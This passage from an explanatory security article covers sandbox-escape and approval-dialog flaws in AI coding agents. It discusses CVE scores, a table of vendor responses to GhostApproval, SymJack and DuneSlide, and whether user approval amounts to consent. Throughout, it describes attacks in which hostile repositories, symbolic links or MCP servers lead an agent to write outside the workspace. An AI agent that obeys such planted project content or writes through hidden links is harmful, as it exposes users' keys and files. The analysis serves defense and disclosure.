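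NIST's ratings can also seem inconsistent. Aqua Security's vulnerability database lists a version 3 score of 9.9 for CVE-2026-26268, the Cursor flaw involving Git's configuration. NIST decided that the flaw's harm reached beyond the vulnerable component, which raises the score. It did not decide the same for CVE-2026-50549, although both flaws let an attacker escape Cursor's sandbox.

Cursor's link flaw is still clearly the more serious of the two. CISA's separate assessments in the official records support this, rating the Cursor attack as automatable with total technical impact (MITRE) and the Claude Code attack as not automatable with partial impact (MITRE). But the 7.5-point difference between the scores of 9.8 and 2.3 has no meaning under either version.

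### What the vendors did

The table combines the responses to GhostApproval, SymJack and DuneSlide. A dash means that the researchers reported nothing to that company under that name.

| Company | GhostApproval | SymJack | DuneSlide | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Declined | Declined | – | Terminal dialogs improved; VS Code extension still hid link destinations in November |
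| Google | Fixed in Antigravity 1.19.6 | Declined for Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | – | No SymJack fix as of May |
| Cursor | Fixed in 3.0 | Declined as a duplicate | Rejected, reopened, fixed in 3.0 | No separate SymJack fix as of May |
| Amazon | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 | – | – | Fixed in May |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | Acknowledged | – | – | No fix as of July |
| Augment | Acknowledged | – | – | No fix as of July |
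| xAI | – | Unanswered | – | No reply as of May |
| GitHub | – | Unanswered | – | No reply as of May |
| OpenAI | – | No response published | – | Codex added to the findings on May 27 |

The entries from May and July may be out of date, since a vendor can change a dialog without announcing it, as Anthropic did.

Cursor rejected the DuneSlide reports on February 23, four days after Cato sent them. According to Ravia, the company said its threat model (the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand) didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official server for the project-tracking service Linear. Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team on February 26, and the team reopened them. The user in this attack never approved the harmful write, so Cursor couldn't have blamed the user for approving it carelessly.

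Google's responses to GhostApproval and SymJack are difficult to reconcile. It fixed the GhostApproval link problem in Antigravity's edit dialog, but classed SymJack as a user attacking themselves because the victim has to clone a malicious project and approve a command. The GhostApproval victim also had to clone a malicious project and approve an edit. GhostApproval used a file tool and SymJack used a shell copy, but that difference doesn't change who the attacker is.

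### Did the user agree to it?

Anthropic's reply to Wiz relies on the user having trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Utevsky received a similar answer about SymJack. Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, also excludes symbolic links and aliased commands that get around permission prompts.

There is a good argument for this position. The attack fails unless the user downloads a hostile project, trusts it, has the agent follow its instructions and approves the result. A user who does all that may also run the project's tests, which can do anything the user can do unless a sandbox stops them. In that case, a link gives the attacker little more. A vendor also can't make every file in a stranger's project safe, so it has to limit what it takes responsibility for.

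Wiz and Utevsky reply that people can't consent to something without accurate information about it. Utevsky also compares Google's answer to the early reaction to ClickFix, an attack that tricks people into running a harmful command themselves. Security professionals first dismissed it as the victim's own doing, but now recognize it as common and dangerous.

Folder trust gives Anthropic's position in this dispute little support, because the company doesn't treat it as agreement to everything. CVE-2026-25724 also involved a link in a folder that the user would normally have trusted, and Anthropic published it as a vulnerability on February 6, 2026. Nine days later, it rejected Wiz's report. The main difference is that Claude Code broke the user's own deny rule in the first case, while in the second the user approved the action in a dialog. Anthropic's position therefore depends on that approval,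 and on what the dialog showed the user.

Anthropic has since limited which Claude Code settings a project can change. Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reported in October that Claude Code now ignores a project setting that would turn off permission checks and starts in Manual mode instead.

Auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default, further weakens the argument from user approval. If the classifier allows a harmful write, the user has trusted the folder but hasn't approved the write.

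### A link the user made

Ana's forgotten link to her gardening list involves no attacker. She created it, and she had good reason to trust the folder. Anthropic's exclusion makes sense here, and Utevsky thinks it was meant for developers' own shortcuts like hers. Refusing to follow any such link would also break projects that rely on them.

The user needed to know which file the agent was about to empty, so a dialog that leaves out the link's destination has a defect worth fixing. But the accident doesn't need a CVE number, because nobody used the link to get around a security rule.

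### A link in a stranger's project

If the link came with a repository that Ana cloned, she could have found it with a detailed file listing before trusting the folder. But few people inspect every file first, and many ask an agent about an unfamiliar project because they haven't read it yet.

The vendors' argument has some force if Ana was going to run the project's code anyway. It is much weaker if she only wanted a summary or a small edit, because the link may then be the only way the stranger can reach her other files. The approval dialog is supposed to protect her from actions she didn't foresee when she trusted the folder. Ana sees only what the harness displays, but the harness can check where the link leads just before the write.

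The consent argument therefore seems right for this case. But if the dialog clearly shows that the edit will change `/home/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys`, outside the workspace, and Ana approves it anyway, much of the responsibility moves to her. Even then, the vendor should remember that few people read these prompts closely.

### A build machine with nobody present

Neither side's argument applies well to a build machine that approves every action automatically. Nobody reads the trust dialog or the prompt, so the vendor can't point to a user's approval of the write, and a more accurate dialog wouldn't help. Google's description of a user attacking themselves doesn't fit at all, because a stranger can propose the change and the harm can reach everyone who installs the finished software.

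The closest thing to consent is the decision of whoever set up the machine, perhaps months before the attacker proposed a change. That person is responsible for letting an agent process strangers' changes on a machine that holds valuable credentials, while the vendor is responsible for what its product does by default when nobody is there to approve its actions. Utevsky found that Anthropic's GitHub action automatically enabled a project's MCP servers, which was a risky choice for Anthropic to make on the team's behalf.

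Utevsky recommends that teams keep machines that handle outside changes separate from those that hold production secrets, and that they automatically reject proposed changes to the agent's configuration, server lists or instruction files. Automatic rejection would block some legitimate updates, so a trusted colleague would need a way to review and apply those by hand.
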